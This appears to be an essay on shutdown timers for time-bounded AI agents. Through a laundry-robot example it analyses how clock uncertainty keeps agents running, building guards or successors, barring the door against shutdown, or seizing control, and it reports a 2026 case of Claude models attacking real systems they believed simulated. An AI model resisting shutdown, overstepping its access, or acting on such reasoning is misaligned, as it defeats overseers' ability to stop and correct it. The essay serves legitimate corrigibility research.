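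The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) examines Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning and shows that the model sometimes doubted the date even when it could search the web. In one case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as support for its theory that it was being tested on imaginary events. In another, it considered a "miscalibrated system clock" as a possible explanation. It nearly always gave a reasonable answer in the end, so the doubt mostly slowed it down.

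A capable reasoner could reach the same conclusion if its starting beliefs were wrong. Suppose the laundry robot wakes up and its clock shows a date two years later than expected. It had given 0.1% credence to having been in storage for that long, and 0.5% to being in a test that displayed such a date. If nothing else would produce that reading, its credence in the test becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The robot should have concluded that its deadline had passed, but it now mostly believes that it is in a test, where the deadline might still be ahead. A better estimate of how long it may have been switched off would correct this. Models trained on data that ends months or years before people use them need the same correction.

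An AI's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation has already contributed to real harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner meant the models did have access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, according to its statement as quoted by Willison (2026).

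In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The State of AI reports that the model at first recognised that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because it took a system date of 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment. It didn't reconsider when automated scanners began installing the package.

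Here the date affected Claude's behavior, whereas with Gemini it only led to puzzled reasoning. But the prompt had already told Claude that it was in a simulation, so the case is weak evidence of how often a model would reach that belief unaided. Claude also doubted whether the displayed date was genuine, which is clock uncertainty, and no deadline depended on the answer. Neither model was unsure whether its instructions referred to simulated or host time.

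## Why doubt about the clock keeps an agent acting

One critic of the shutdown timer objected that a time-bounded agent will keep acting if it has any uncertainty about the time, in case its clock is wrong. If the deadline is flat, the critic is right, however small the uncertainty is.

### Only open readings affect the choice

The laundry robot from the earlier example started at 14:00, planned for two minutes and folded for one, and then a technician suspended its computer from 14:03 to 14:08. It folds four shirts a minute, so it had folded 12 by 14:10 and 20 by 14:12. It then had 180 of its 600 cycles left, enough for 12 more shirts.

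If the deadline is in wall-clock time, only the first 12 shirts count, and nothing the robot does now can change that. If the deadline is in steps, the robot gets 32 by carrying on and 20 by stopping. Suppose its credence in the step-count reading is only one in a million:

| Action at 14:12 | Utility if wall-clock (credence 0.999999) | Utility if step count (credence 0.000001) | Expected utility |
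|---|---|---|---|
| Keep folding | 12 | 32 | 12.000020 |
| Switch off | 12 | 20 | 12.000008 |

Folding is better by twelve millionths of a shirt, so the robot folds.

In general, let p_i be the agent's credence in reading i, and U_i(a) the utility of action a under that reading. The expected utility of a is then Σ p_i U_i(a). With a flat deadline, each closed reading gives every remaining action the same utility, so all the closed readings together contribute a constant C:

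EU(a) = C + Σ_open p_i U_i(a)

where the sum now covers only the open readings. C is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them. If there is only one open reading, its credence multiplies every difference that remains and can't change which action comes out on top. The robot is almost certain that its time is up, and it works exactly as hard as it would if it were certain of the opposite.

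This calculation assumes that the robot treats doubt about which clock its deadline refers to like doubt about a fact, and weights each reading by its credence in that reading. The weighting is easy here because both readings measure utility in shirts.

When several readings are open, each one's influence depends on its credence multiplied by how much is at stake under it. Suppose the robot has a credence of one in a thousand in a reading with three minutes left, and one in a million in a reading with 30 years left. It could fold straight away or spend a day building a second robot. If it builds, it gives up about 0.018 expected shirts that it would have folded itself. The second robot would fold about 63 million shirts in 30 years, which is 63 expected shirts even at one in a million, so the robot's choice depends on the less probable reading. The 1% credence in a fast simulation had the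 same effect.

With a single open reading, the robot gains nothing by finding out whether its time is up. If the deadline has passed, no action is better than any other, and if it hasn't, the robot would do what it was going to do anyway. Omohundro, by contrast, expected his chess machine to investigate whether a year had really gone by. A robot with a flat deadline would investigate only if two open readings recommended different actions, as the three-minute and 30-year readings do.

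Omohundro found the same structure when he tried to repair the chess machine. He considered giving it no utility if the world was not as its designers believed. He then realised that an agent choosing between a model of reality with a lot of utility and one with none would prefer to act only as if the first were true, and might not want to find out otherwise. It disturbed him that an agent's desires could affect how it updates its beliefs. The laundry robot's beliefs, however, don't have to change. If asked, it could honestly report that the deadline had almost certainly passed, but that belief doesn't affect which action it prefers.

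### Effort and damage after the deadline

Most people would not work an evening for a one-in-a-million chance of getting paid, because they would be certain to lose the evening. The robot has no certain loss to weigh against a small chance of gain unless its utility function counts one.

Suppose the robot's utility function subtracts something for the electricity it uses before the deadline, and that three more minutes of folding would use electricity worth five shirts. Under the step-count reading, carrying on gains 12 − 5 = 7 shirts. Under the wall-clock reading, the electricity no longer counts. The expected gain is seven millionths of a shirt, so the robot still folds. It would stop if the electricity were worth more than 12 shirts, but it would then also stop if it were sure that it had three minutes left.

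For a small credence to stop the robot, the designers need a loss that applies whether or not the deadline has passed. Suppose the robot loses a thousandth of a shirt for every minute it runs, for ever. Three more minutes then lose it 0.003 shirts for certain, and running is worth that only if its credence in the open reading is above one in 4,000. But the deadline is then no longer flat, because the robot can still lose something under every reading. A penalty for running late is a larger loss of the same kind.

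The shutdown timer's defender guessed that an agent almost sure to shut down on time would not build a successor just to make the shutdown slightly more certain. A critic replied that this assumes building the successor would lose the agent a comparable amount of expected utility. An agent that has finished its task with half a day to spare will pursue whatever small gains in expected utility remain.

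Slight doubt about the time can also give an agent a reason to do harm. Suppose the robot knows that its deadline is 14:10 by the wall clock. Its clock shows 14:12, but it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the clock being fast and 14:10 still being ahead. A neighbour offers to fold one extra shirt immediately if the robot installs a device that will burn down the laundry if it is really past 14:10, and do nothing otherwise. The robot accepts because it gains a millionth of a shirt in expectation, and the almost certain fire doesn't lower its utility, which ignores anything after the deadline. A robot that was completely sure of the time would have no preference about the device.

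### Deadlines with a long tail

Clock errors and rival readings often leave an agent with a range of possible deadlines. Let F(t) be its credence that the deadline falls at or before time t. A shirt folded at t counts only if the deadline is later than t, so its expected value is 1 − F(t). Horvitz and Seiver describe uncertain deadlines the same way.

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) derives the same weight for a different purpose, choosing between programs that all solve a problem correctly but take unpredictable amounts of time. If a solution is worth 1 before an unknown cut-off and 0 afterwards, the best program is the one with the highest average of 1 − F(t) over its possible running times t.

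They also ask which distribution to use if one knows very little about the cut-off. They recommend the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions to what is known. An upper limit on the cut-off leads to a uniform distribution, an average leads to an exponential one, and an order of magnitude leads to a Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail. In the robot's case, these could give the following weights:

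| What the robot knows | Weight at minute t | Minute 5 | Minute 20 | Minute 60 | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline falls within 20 minutes | 1 − t/20, then 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It falls after ten minutes on average | e^(−t/10) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 3 × 10^−63 |
| It is at least ten minutes, probably some tens of minutes | 1, then 10/t from minute 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.007 |

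The first weight reaches zero because the robot has ruled out any deadline after 20 minutes. The other two never reach zero, so with them the robot can always gain something by folding another shirt.

The weights fall over time, but the robot doesn't lose interest in the future as they do. What matters for its next action is how the later weights compare with each other. With the exponential weight, a shirt folded ten minutes from now is always worth 37% as much as one folded now, whether the robot has been running for a minute or a day. Suppose it gets a new pile of shirts and can again plan for x minutes to reach a speed of 3 + 0.5x shirts a minute. The value of the pile is proportional to

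(3 + 0.5x) × 10 × e^(−x/10)

which is highest at x = 4. The robot plans for four minutes if the pile arrives at the start, and for four minutes if it arrives an hour later, when the deadline has almost certainly passed.

With the Pareto weight, the robot becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. At minute 20, a shirt folded 20 minutes later is worth half as much as one folded now. After a day, the same is true of a shirt folded a day later. This happens because the cases in which the deadline was early have dropped out of the comparison, leaving those in which it is very late, and not because the robot has learned that its deadline is late. The total of these weights over all future time is infinite, so if the robot and the laundry could last forever, the expected number of shirts would be infinite too.

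These tails do little harm in the setting that Graham and colleagues study. They point out that people eventually end any run that takes too long and fall back on another plan. They also prove that one can estimate a program's score from runs that were cut short, because very long runs add almost nothing to it. But even a negligible contribution can decide a choice when the options are otherwise equal, as they are for the robot once the time limit has passed under the other readings.

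### Why more evidence may not help

A long tail would do no harm if the robot could rule out late deadlines completely. But under Cromwell's rule, it should not assign a probability of zero to anything that could be true. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

The rule holds because an agent updates its credence in a possibility by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how likely the evidence was if that possibility were true. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so a robot that gave no credence to its clock being fast could never discover that it was, even if every other clock in the building showed an earlier time. A credence that starts above zero likewise stays above zero unless the agent sees evidence that the possibility strictly rules out, which is why Arbital's broomstick always has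 a reason to pour another bucket.

The rule usually exempts matters of logic and definition. If the robot's utility function defines t as the step counter, the robot can be certain that its deadline is in steps, but it still can't be certain that the counter is accurate. A robot with limited computing power may also doubt its reasoning about what its utility function means, just as it could doubt a long calculation.

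A robot that doubts its clock can make the doubt very small by checking other clocks. Suppose it starts with a 10% credence that its clock is fast and 14:10 hasn't come. It then checks five independent clocks, and all of them show that 14:10 has passed. If each clock is 99 times as likely to show this when 14:10 has passed as when it hasn't, the robot's credence that 14:10 is still ahead falls to about one in 86 billion.

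Now suppose the robot has a 10% credence that the deadline is in steps. Which shirts count depends on how the deadline is interpreted, but the five clocks and the cycle counter show the same values either way, so the robot's credence stays at 10%. With 180 cycles left, carrying on is still worth 1.2 expected shirts.

Uncertainty about a single clock can also end by itself, as the doubt about a clock set an hour fast did at 15:10. With several candidate clocks, the robot has to wait for the slowest, and it may be able to delay that clock. If the time might refer to a step count, for example, the robot can delay the count just by sitting and thinking.

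### An argument of the same form in ethics

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, makes a very similar argument about morality. He imagines having to send a runaway trolley left or right, with a credence of 0.01 in a moral theory that favours left and 0.99 in nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. Ross concludes that he should send it left, because his credence in the moral theory gives him a reason to do so and his credence in nihilism gives him no reason to send it right.

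Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, sets out two objections to this argument. The first, from the philosopher William MacAskill, is that the rule Ross seems to rely on can lead in a circle. The rule is that you should choose one option over another if some theory you find possible favours it and none favours the other. Suppose you give some credence to three theories about the options O, P and Q. The first ranks O above P, the second ranks P above Q, and the third ranks Q above O. None of them can compare the remaining option with the two it ranks. The rule then tells you to choose O over P, P over Q and Q over O.

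MacAskill's repaired rule applies only if all the other theories rate the two options as equal. This is a problem for Ross because nihilism, as he describes it, denies that any two options are even equally good. The argument about deadlines doesn't have this problem, because a closed reading gives folding and switching off the same utility. In Ross's terms, a closed reading is like a "uniform" theory, on which every option is as good as every other.

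A deadline in the fundamental world's time could behave more like nihilism. If the levels of simulation never end, this deadline refers to no clock, and the utility of folding may be undefined. One undefined term makes the whole expected-utility sum undefined. Tarsney handles nihilism by adopting a weaker definition of equality from the philosopher John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other, everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. If nothing is better or worse than anything else, all options are trivially equal. Under that definition, the reading with no clock would not affect the agent's choice either, but the designers would have to build the definition into the agent.

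The second objection is that nihilism denies all claims about what one should do, including the rule that Ross needs. Someone with 0.99 credence in nihilism can therefore have at most 0.01 credence in that rule. Tarsney thinks the best answer is that some principles of rational choice apply to people whether or not they believe them. The robot doesn't need this answer, because a closed reading only concerns which shirts count and doesn't affect expected-utility maximisation.

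Ross presents his conclusion as good advice for someone who suspects that nothing matters. The same conclusion is a problem for the designers of the laundry robot, because the robot ignores the readings they hoped would make it stop.

### Asking for evidence, and paying the agent to be off

Tyler's demand for good evidence matters if running late carries a penalty, because the size of the agent's credence then affects what it does, and evidence determines that size. The robot that loses a thousandth of a shirt per minute stops if its evidence lowers its credence in the open reading to below one in 4,000.

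With a flat deadline, better evidence only lowers the agent's credence that the deadline hasn't passed, and that credence multiplies both sides of the comparison between actions. A robot that cuts it from one in a million to one in a billion folds the same shirts. Tyler's reply would work if good evidence allowed the agent to drop the doubt entirely, but then the agent would no longer be the plain expected-utility maximiser he describes at the start of his talk.

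His other reply, that the designers can make being off worth as much as staying on, does answer the argument. The robot then has no reason to resist being switched off, though it also has no reason to switch itself off. A fixed bonus for switching off would give it a reason. At 14:12, folding is worth twelve millionths of a shirt more than switching off, so a bonus of twenty millionths is enough, yet far too small to make the robot stop at 14:01. But the bonus has to count under the closed readings too. If it stops counting at the deadline, the robot values it at a millionth of its full value, so the bonus would have to exceed 12 shirts.

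The designers also need to know how much the agent might expect to gain from its open readings. If the robot has a 10% credence in the step-count reading, the bonus has to be more than 1.2 shirts. If it has a one-in-a-million credence in a reading with 30 years left, the bonus has to be more than 63 shirts, and larger still if the robot could build helpers.

Tyler also suggests a quiet period before the agent is due to switch off, in which its utility depends on not doing any of the things that previously earned it utility. This gives the agent a reason to call off its helpers. The quiet period has to start at some time on some clock, so the agent could doubt whether it has started. But the robot now gains utility by stopping if the period has started. It will stop if that gain, weighted by its credence that the period has started, is larger than the utility it expects from more folding.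 Like the bonus, the quiet period works because the agent still has utility at stake after the work is due to end.

### The dangers of drastic checking

Bostrom gives the related example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips and never stops checking its count. One published answer is that drastic checking is itself dangerous. A machine that has to make a set number of paperclips every year could turn the Earth into computers to look for errors, but that might provoke people to fight back or cause a geological disaster, and either could disrupt the next year's production. After thousands of recounts, the machine should think these dangers more likely than a counting error.

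Suppose the chance of an error has fallen to one in a billion, and taking over the Earth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining next year's production. If both years count equally, the machine shouldn't take over the Earth. But it should still recount if that would halve the remaining doubt and had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing trouble. So this reply answers the extreme form of the argument, in which the machine uses up the world, but not the claim that the machine never stops.

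The laundry robot also ignores any danger that would arise only after the latest deadline it considers possible. If it is sure that only three minutes remain, it has no reason to avoid provoking retaliation tomorrow, though it also has little time to do anything drastic. If it thinks the deadline might be 30 years away, it has a reason for restraint, because retaliation could greatly reduce the number of shirts it launders. But that reason weakens as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation.

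The same answer also recommends a time limit, because a machine told to finish within ten minutes has either succeeded or failed when the time is up. But a machine that isn't sure the ten minutes are over still has a reason to keep going.

### Agents that ignore small chances or settle for enough

An agent could also round very small credences down to zero. Ordinary computers already do this to some extent. A program that stores utilities as standard 64-bit numbers can't distinguish 12 from 12 plus a quadrillionth of half a shirt. If the robot calculated each total separately in this format, folding and switching off would have equal totals once its credence in the step-count reading fell below about 4 × 10^−17. The difference would reappear if the program compared only the utility each action adds, or if more shirts were at stake.

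With a deliberate threshold of one in a million, the exponential robot would take about 2 hours and 18 minutes to start ignoring the possibility that its deadline was still ahead. The Pareto robot would take 19 years. The threshold also has to apply to the open readings as a group. Otherwise, a robot with a 1% doubt spread evenly over 20,000 possible deadlines would ignore the whole doubt, because each deadline has a credence of only one in two million. A threshold this low would not make a robot ignore a 10% credence that the deadline is in steps.

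Once the robot ignores its remaining doubt, it again has no preference between switching off and setting fire to the ironing board. The shutdown timer's defender suggested a tie-breaker, which is that once the agent has got as much utility as it can, it should use as little energy as possible. A strict maximiser with any doubt left would never apply this rule, because its options never tie exactly. Combined with a threshold, the tie-breaker gives the robot a reason to switch off.

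Some agents don't maximise. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at a good enough result. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it has reached that range. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is therefore more than an easier way to approximate the best result.

How long the agent keeps acting also depends on how certain it needs to be that it has reached the range. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The agent wants an option whose average reward is above some level, and it accepts a probability δ of being wrong about whether an option qualifies. If δ is zero, the agent never stops exploring, because no finite number of trials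 can make it certain, but if δ is above zero, it settles on a set of acceptable options after a finite time.

Suppose the laundry robot wants to be 99% sure that it folded at least ten shirts before its deadline. By 14:12, it has folded 12 shirts in time if the deadline is in wall-clock time, and 20 if it is in steps. It has met its target under both readings and places no value on further shirts, so doubt about the clock gives it no reason to continue, even if its credence in the step-count reading is 10% or 50%.

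A target of 30 shirts would change the result. The robot can no longer meet it under the wall-clock reading, but can still reach 32 shirts under the step-count reading. It gives the step-count reading 10% credence, so it can never be more than 10% sure of success. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* avoids such cases by assuming that at least one option can meet the agent's level. If the robot instead gets as close to 99% certainty as it can, it keeps folding, as a maximiser would.

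A robot that has met its target doesn't necessarily switch off, because any action that keeps the target met is acceptable, including folding more shirts or building a second robot. But its options now really do tie, so the energy-saving rule applies, and the robot will switch off if that uses less energy than anything else it could do.

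## Penalties for running past the deadline

With a flat deadline, the laundry robot ignores every reading under which its time is up. A penalty for running late makes it take those readings into account. Omohundro gave no figure for his chess machine's penalty, but the proposal for a shutdown timer gives a figure for its own.

### The shutdown timer

The timer joins two time-bounded utility functions end to end. The first rewards the agent for its task over τ steps. The second then takes over for one or more penalty steps. In each of these, the agent gets nothing if it is off, and if it is still running it loses

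C × τ × (R_max − R_min)

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step of the task, so τ × (R_max − R_min) is the gap between the best and worst possible totals. The designers choose C, a number greater than 1. If the laundry robot folds between zero and four shirts a minute, the gap over ten minutes is 40 shirts, and with C = 10 the penalty is 400 shirts.

An optimal agent with this utility function switches off in time with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C. To prove this, suppose the best course of action left the agent running with a probability above 1/C. Then:

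- the agent would get at most τ × R_max from the task;
- its expected penalty would be more than (1/C) × C × τ × (R_max − R_min), which is τ × (R_max − R_min);
- its expected utility would therefore be below τ × R_min.

But an agent that is certain to switch off in time gets at least τ × R_min, however badly it does the task. Switching off would be better, which contradicts the assumption that the first course of action was best.

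For example, if the robot had a 20% chance of running late, its expected utility would be at most 40 − 0.2 × 400 = −40 shirts. It could get zero by switching off at once.

With C = 10 the guarantee is only 90%, but the robot's risk of running late would usually be much lower than 10%. It would accept a 10% risk only in return for 40 shirts, and a risk of at most one in 400 for one extra shirt.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar penalty in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, requiring only that it exceed the highest reward the model could ever receive. That allows a C just above 1, which guarantees very little. Suppose the penalty is 44 shirts and the robot has a plan that earns all 40 shirts but leaves it running past the deadline nine times out of ten. The plan's expected utility is 40 − 0.9 × 44 = 0.4, so the robot would choose it over switching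 off with nothing folded.

Melo and colleagues also propose building a counter into the program to force the model into a final state after a fixed number of steps, whatever the model prefers. However, they point out that if another program keeps calling the model in a loop, the combined system can still run forever.

The proof for the shutdown timer assumes that some course of action is certain to switch the agent off. If the best available switch fails with probability ε, the same steps give a guarantee of 1 − 1/C − ε, so a switch that fails once in a million tries hardly weakens the guarantee. But even a small chance of failure gives the agent a reason to insure itself against the penalty.

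### Two clocks and one penalty

The proof also takes for granted that the agent's deadline has only one reading. Suppose instead that an agent earns one unit of utility per step, and gives credence p to a deadline at step 10 and 1 − p to a deadline at step 20. The penalty lasts one step and is C times the ten units that the agent could earn by the earlier deadline. After step 10, it can stop or carry on to step 20:

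| Action | Utility if the deadline is step 10 | Utility if the deadline is step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop at step 20 | 10 − 10C | 20 |

Stopping at step 10 is better if 10Cp > 10(1 − p), or equivalently if p > 1/(1 + C). With C = 9, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent stops at step 10 even if it is 85% sure that it has ten more steps (p = 0.15). Under a flat deadline, it would have continued even with a one-in-a-million credence in the later reading.

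A longer reading is harder to outweigh. Suppose the later deadline is 1,000 times as far away, at step 10,000, and the agent gives it 1% credence. Carrying on gains 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 units on average and loses 0.99 × 10C = 9.9C, so C has to be above about 10. In general, if the later deadline is L times as far away and has credence q, the agent stops at the earlier one only if

C > q(L − 1)/(1 − q)

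The right-hand side grows with L, so the designers have to set the penalty according to the longest reading the agent takes seriously. At 1% credence, the six-trillion-fold simulation based on Bostrom's estimate would require a C of about 60 billion. If the expected time under the later readings is infinite, as it was for the endless stack of simulations, no finite one-off penalty is enough.

A very large penalty makes the agent stop too early, because the agent would also incur it if a shorter reading of the deadline were correct. Suppose the laundry robot folds four shirts a minute, and its designers want ten minutes of work. The robot gives 1% credence to a deadline after one minute, 98% to ten minutes and 1% to 10,000 minutes, which is about a week. Any one-off penalty between about 410 and 3,560 shirts makes it stop at ten minutes. With a smaller penalty it works for the whole week,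 and with a larger one it stops after the first minute.

If the robot instead gives 10% credence to the one-minute reading and 89% to the ten-minute reading, no such penalty works. The robot runs for the week if the penalty is below about 436 shirts and stops after one minute if it is higher.

### When the penalty is over

The penalty also has to last. Suppose the laundry robot's off switch jams at 14:10, the robot loses its 400 shirts, and a technician frees the switch at 14:12. If the penalty applies only to the first step after the deadline, the robot's utility is flat again by 14:12, and the second condition in Russell and Subramanian's definition of a deadline holds from then on. Even the slightest credence in an open reading is then enough to keep the robot folding.

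A one-step penalty has another loophole. The agent that is unsure between step 10 and step 20 could switch off for step 11 and arrange for something to restart it at step 12. It avoids the penalty if the deadline was step 10, and gets 19 units if the deadline is step 20. This is never worse than stopping for good at step 10, and the agent prefers it however large C is. Someone can usually switch a real computer back on, but formal models can rule out the loophole by treating shutdown as permanent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), for example, models shutdown as entering a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

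The designers can close both gaps by penalizing the robot for every minute it runs late instead of only once, which the timer's formula allows. With the last set of credences (10% for one minute, 89% for ten minutes and 1% for the week), each extra minute between the first and the tenth gains the robot 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 shirts on average and loses it a tenth of the per-minute penalty. After the tenth, each minute gains 0.04 shirts and loses 99% of the per-minute penalty. Any penalty between about 0.04 and 36 shirts a minute therefore makes the robot stop at ten minutes, which no one-off penalty could do. This works because the total penalty grows with the time the robot runs, so a longer reading doesn't need a larger per-minute penalty.

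At one shirt a minute, the penalty has to continue for about seven hours after the deadline to outweigh the week-long reading. It shouldn't continue forever, because any plan with some chance that the robot never stops would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the robot couldn't distinguish a tiny chance from a large one. A low penalty also gives a weaker guarantee of punctuality. By the same proof as before, one shirt a minute limits the chance of running more than 400 minutes late to 10%, but the robot would still accept being three minutes late in return for four more shirts.

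### Making sure of being off

A penalty also gives the agent a reason to care about what happens after it tries to switch off. One critic of the timer imagined an agent that foresees it won't be completely sure that its day is over or that it has shut down. This agent has a strong incentive to keep some control over the world after its shutdown, so that it can complete the shutdown if the first attempt fails. The definition of shutdown would then have to forbid all such influence, even though the agent is looking for ways to have it.

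Suppose the robot's off switch fails once in a thousand times. With a penalty of 400 shirts, the expected loss is 0.4 shirts, or six seconds of folding. The robot would therefore build a guard robot to reliably pull its plug at 14:10 if that took less than six seconds. With C = 1,000, the penalty is 40,000 shirts and the expected loss is 40, so it would give up its whole ten minutes of folding to build the guard. A larger one-off penalty helps with long readings, but it also makes the agent do more to insure itself against the penalty.

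The timer's defender first answered that the proof's assumptions rule out this problem, since an agent with a perfectly reliable way to switch off needs no insurance. The defender thought the proof might need a slightly stronger assumption: for any action the agent could take, another action has the same effect on the outside world and is also certain to switch the agent off. The critic replied that, by Cromwell's rule, no agent can be certain of that.

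The defender granted that cosmic rays can upset any computer, but argued that the agent wouldn't find a successor worth building if the designers kept 1 − 1/C below the probability that shutdown works. For the robot's switch, C would have to be below 1,000. At that limit, protection against a failed shutdown is worth as much to the robot as the entire task, so the designers would need to keep C far lower. Even then, a robot that finished its laundry early would build a guard to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

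An agent might also destroy itself to make sure it stays off. Tyler thinks this would probably happen if designers defined "off" as taking no positive action after a certain date. The machine's owners couldn't reuse it, and the side effects could be severe if it used a nuclear bomb.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests a more detailed definition, which counts an agent as safe only if it has shut down within five minutes of deployment or has shut down without creating any remote subagents. The paper acknowledges that the creation of subagents may be difficult to quantify. The definition also requires a clock to measure the five minutes.

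### Helpers and the quiet period

Tyler wants the machine to treat any helpers it builds as part of its own body, so that it isn't off until they are off too. It should keep track of subcontractors, who may be people or other people's machines, and tell them to stop rather than switch them off. His quiet period, or "quiescent state", gives the machine time to do this before it switches off. He hopes that a machine that is idle when it is switched off will stay idle.

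Suppose the laundry robot could build a helper that folds 20 extra shirts before the deadline, but it loses 400 shirts if the helper keeps running afterwards. It will build the helper only if the chance of failing to recall it is below 5%. The rule also applies to the guard robot. If the guard counts as part of the laundry robot, the laundry robot isn't off while the guard is still watching it, so it has much less reason to leave a guard behind.

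A critic of Tyler's proposal asked what would count as a helper. The machine might write thousands of pieces of code and plant ideas in the minds of people it talks to, and the critic asked whether it would have to erase those as well. The critic also thought that a machine that expected its utility function to change would prepare for the change, for instance by deleting its records of its helpers so that it couldn't call them off.

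The reply was that the machine has a single, unchanging utility function, which assigns value to winding down at the end and so gives a low score to a plan that leaves forgotten helpers running. This answers the point about deleting records if the penalty depends on what the helpers really do. If it depends on which helpers the machine remembers, the machine can avoid the penalty by deleting the records, just as it could by freezing a clock display. What counts as a helper remains an open question. Tyler admits that designers would have to specify the off state laboriously. He also suggests a simpler precaution, switching the machine off regularly to inspect it, but expects its usefulness to tempt people to skip this.

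### Agents whose only goal is to be off

The shutdown timer makes being off more valuable than running only after the deadline. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how much this comparison depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In their version of the AIXI model, an agent's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, and prove that the agent treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever.

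An agent that knows its environment then avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are always negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's best action unchanged, but here it can turn an agent that protects itself into one that ends its own run at the first opportunity. The timer has a similar effect on the laundry robot at 14:10, after which staying on can no longer earn it shirts and can only lose them.

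Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal, from the beginning, is to be shut down. The designers make this goal hard to reach. In one example, the off button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer the agent access in return for completed tasks. An agent that can't break the lock does the tasks, while one that has learned to hack opens the safe and switches itself off. This removes a dangerous machine and warns its designers about what it could do.

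The goal of being shut down has no deadline, so doubt about the time gives the agent no reason to keep running. Goldstein and Robinson note that a goal with a date, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, may protect against endless checking, but that an agent unsure of the date might still keep going. They think a shutdown-seeking agent is unlikely to have this problem. Once it has been shut down, it can't do anything more. It also can't wrongly believe that it has been shut down, because, as Descartes argued, anything that is thinking can be certain that it exists.

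Descartes' argument doesn't resolve the critic's objection to the timer, because the agent in that objection is worried about the future. Before it presses the button, the agent can't be sure that the button will work or that nobody will restart the agent afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that fears it will have only one attempt at shutting down, and so might try to disempower humanity first. They reply that people might respond by preventing it from shutting down at all, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. That seems right for an agent that people could easily stop, but less so for a much more powerful one.

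The details of the goal also matter. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. An agent that regards every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none remained.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the same idea with two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software. A simple off button sits between the inner and outer sandboxes. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an agent with any dangerous ability can escape it, and the outer one as strong as they can. Conitzer shares the critic's concern about insurance. He warns that the agent might create other AI systems to check that it is really off, or change the world to make its backup plans more likely to work. He also asks what the agent would do if it suspected the whole setup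 was a simulation.

Without a deadline, nobody knows when the agent will stop. Conitzer imagines people coming to depend on a powerful system that then reaches the button after years of service. He therefore prefers obstacles that an agent can get past either immediately or never. A shutdown timer has the advantage that users know when to expect the agent to stop, at least if they and the agent interpret the deadline the same way.

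A shutdown-seeking agent also has a reason to influence the people who control the button, for example by producing disturbing pictures until they switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown, which keeps the agent barely running, with too little computing power to continue. The problem extends beyond their proposal. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The timer avoids this problem at the deadline because no one has to press a button.

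Training can also go wrong if an agent that is supposed to want shutdown learns to value the steps towards it, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes. Such an agent may stay on to keep taking those steps. For instance, it might walk towards the off switch, turn back, and walk towards it again.

### Limits of the timer

The timer doesn't let anyone stop the agent early. Until the deadline, the laundry robot has a reason to bar the door against people who would switch it off. The timer's defender agreed that it is hardly a form of corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction), because nobody gives the agent any input after it starts.

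The task itself can also reward long-term plans. If the designers reward the agent for imitating people, it may copy their long-term pursuit of money and influence, because people care about what happens after the agent's deadline.

Trade has a similar effect. Under a flat deadline, the laundry robot accepted 20 shirts from a neighbour in return for a helper that would work the following year. If the helper counts as part of the robot, a penalty of 400 shirts rules out that bargain. But the robot could still sell the neighbour its building plans and let the neighbour build the helper. The defender conceded that the timer does not prevent such trades.

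The neighbour doesn't need a long horizon either. Suppose a new robot starts every five minutes, and each one runs for ten. The first robot builds a generator that will last for years, and gives it to the second in return for help with its folding. The second can later trade it to the third, and so on. Each robot has a reason to maintain the generator and protect it from people who might take it, although none values anything beyond its own ten minutes.

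Designers might want a series of short runs, with an inspection after each one, to get more work from the agent without giving it a long deadline. The defender thought this could work if the training process kept the runs separate. But if rewards from later runs shape what the agent learns to do in earlier ones, it may learn to prepare for the next run, in which case the first deadline no longer limits what it cares about.

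The proof also applies only to optimal agents. Training usually produces only approximately optimal agents, which might pursue a goal of their own with no deadline in situations that differ from their training.

A time-bounded agent is useful only for tasks that fit within its deadline. The defender did not think the timer could be applied directly to saving the world, because any agent with enough time and options to do that could also take control of it. Such an agent would probably prefer to take control, since that would secure its rewards for the rest of its run. It could then switch off exactly on time and leave behind damage that people couldn't easily repair.

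## Ways to fix which clock the deadline means

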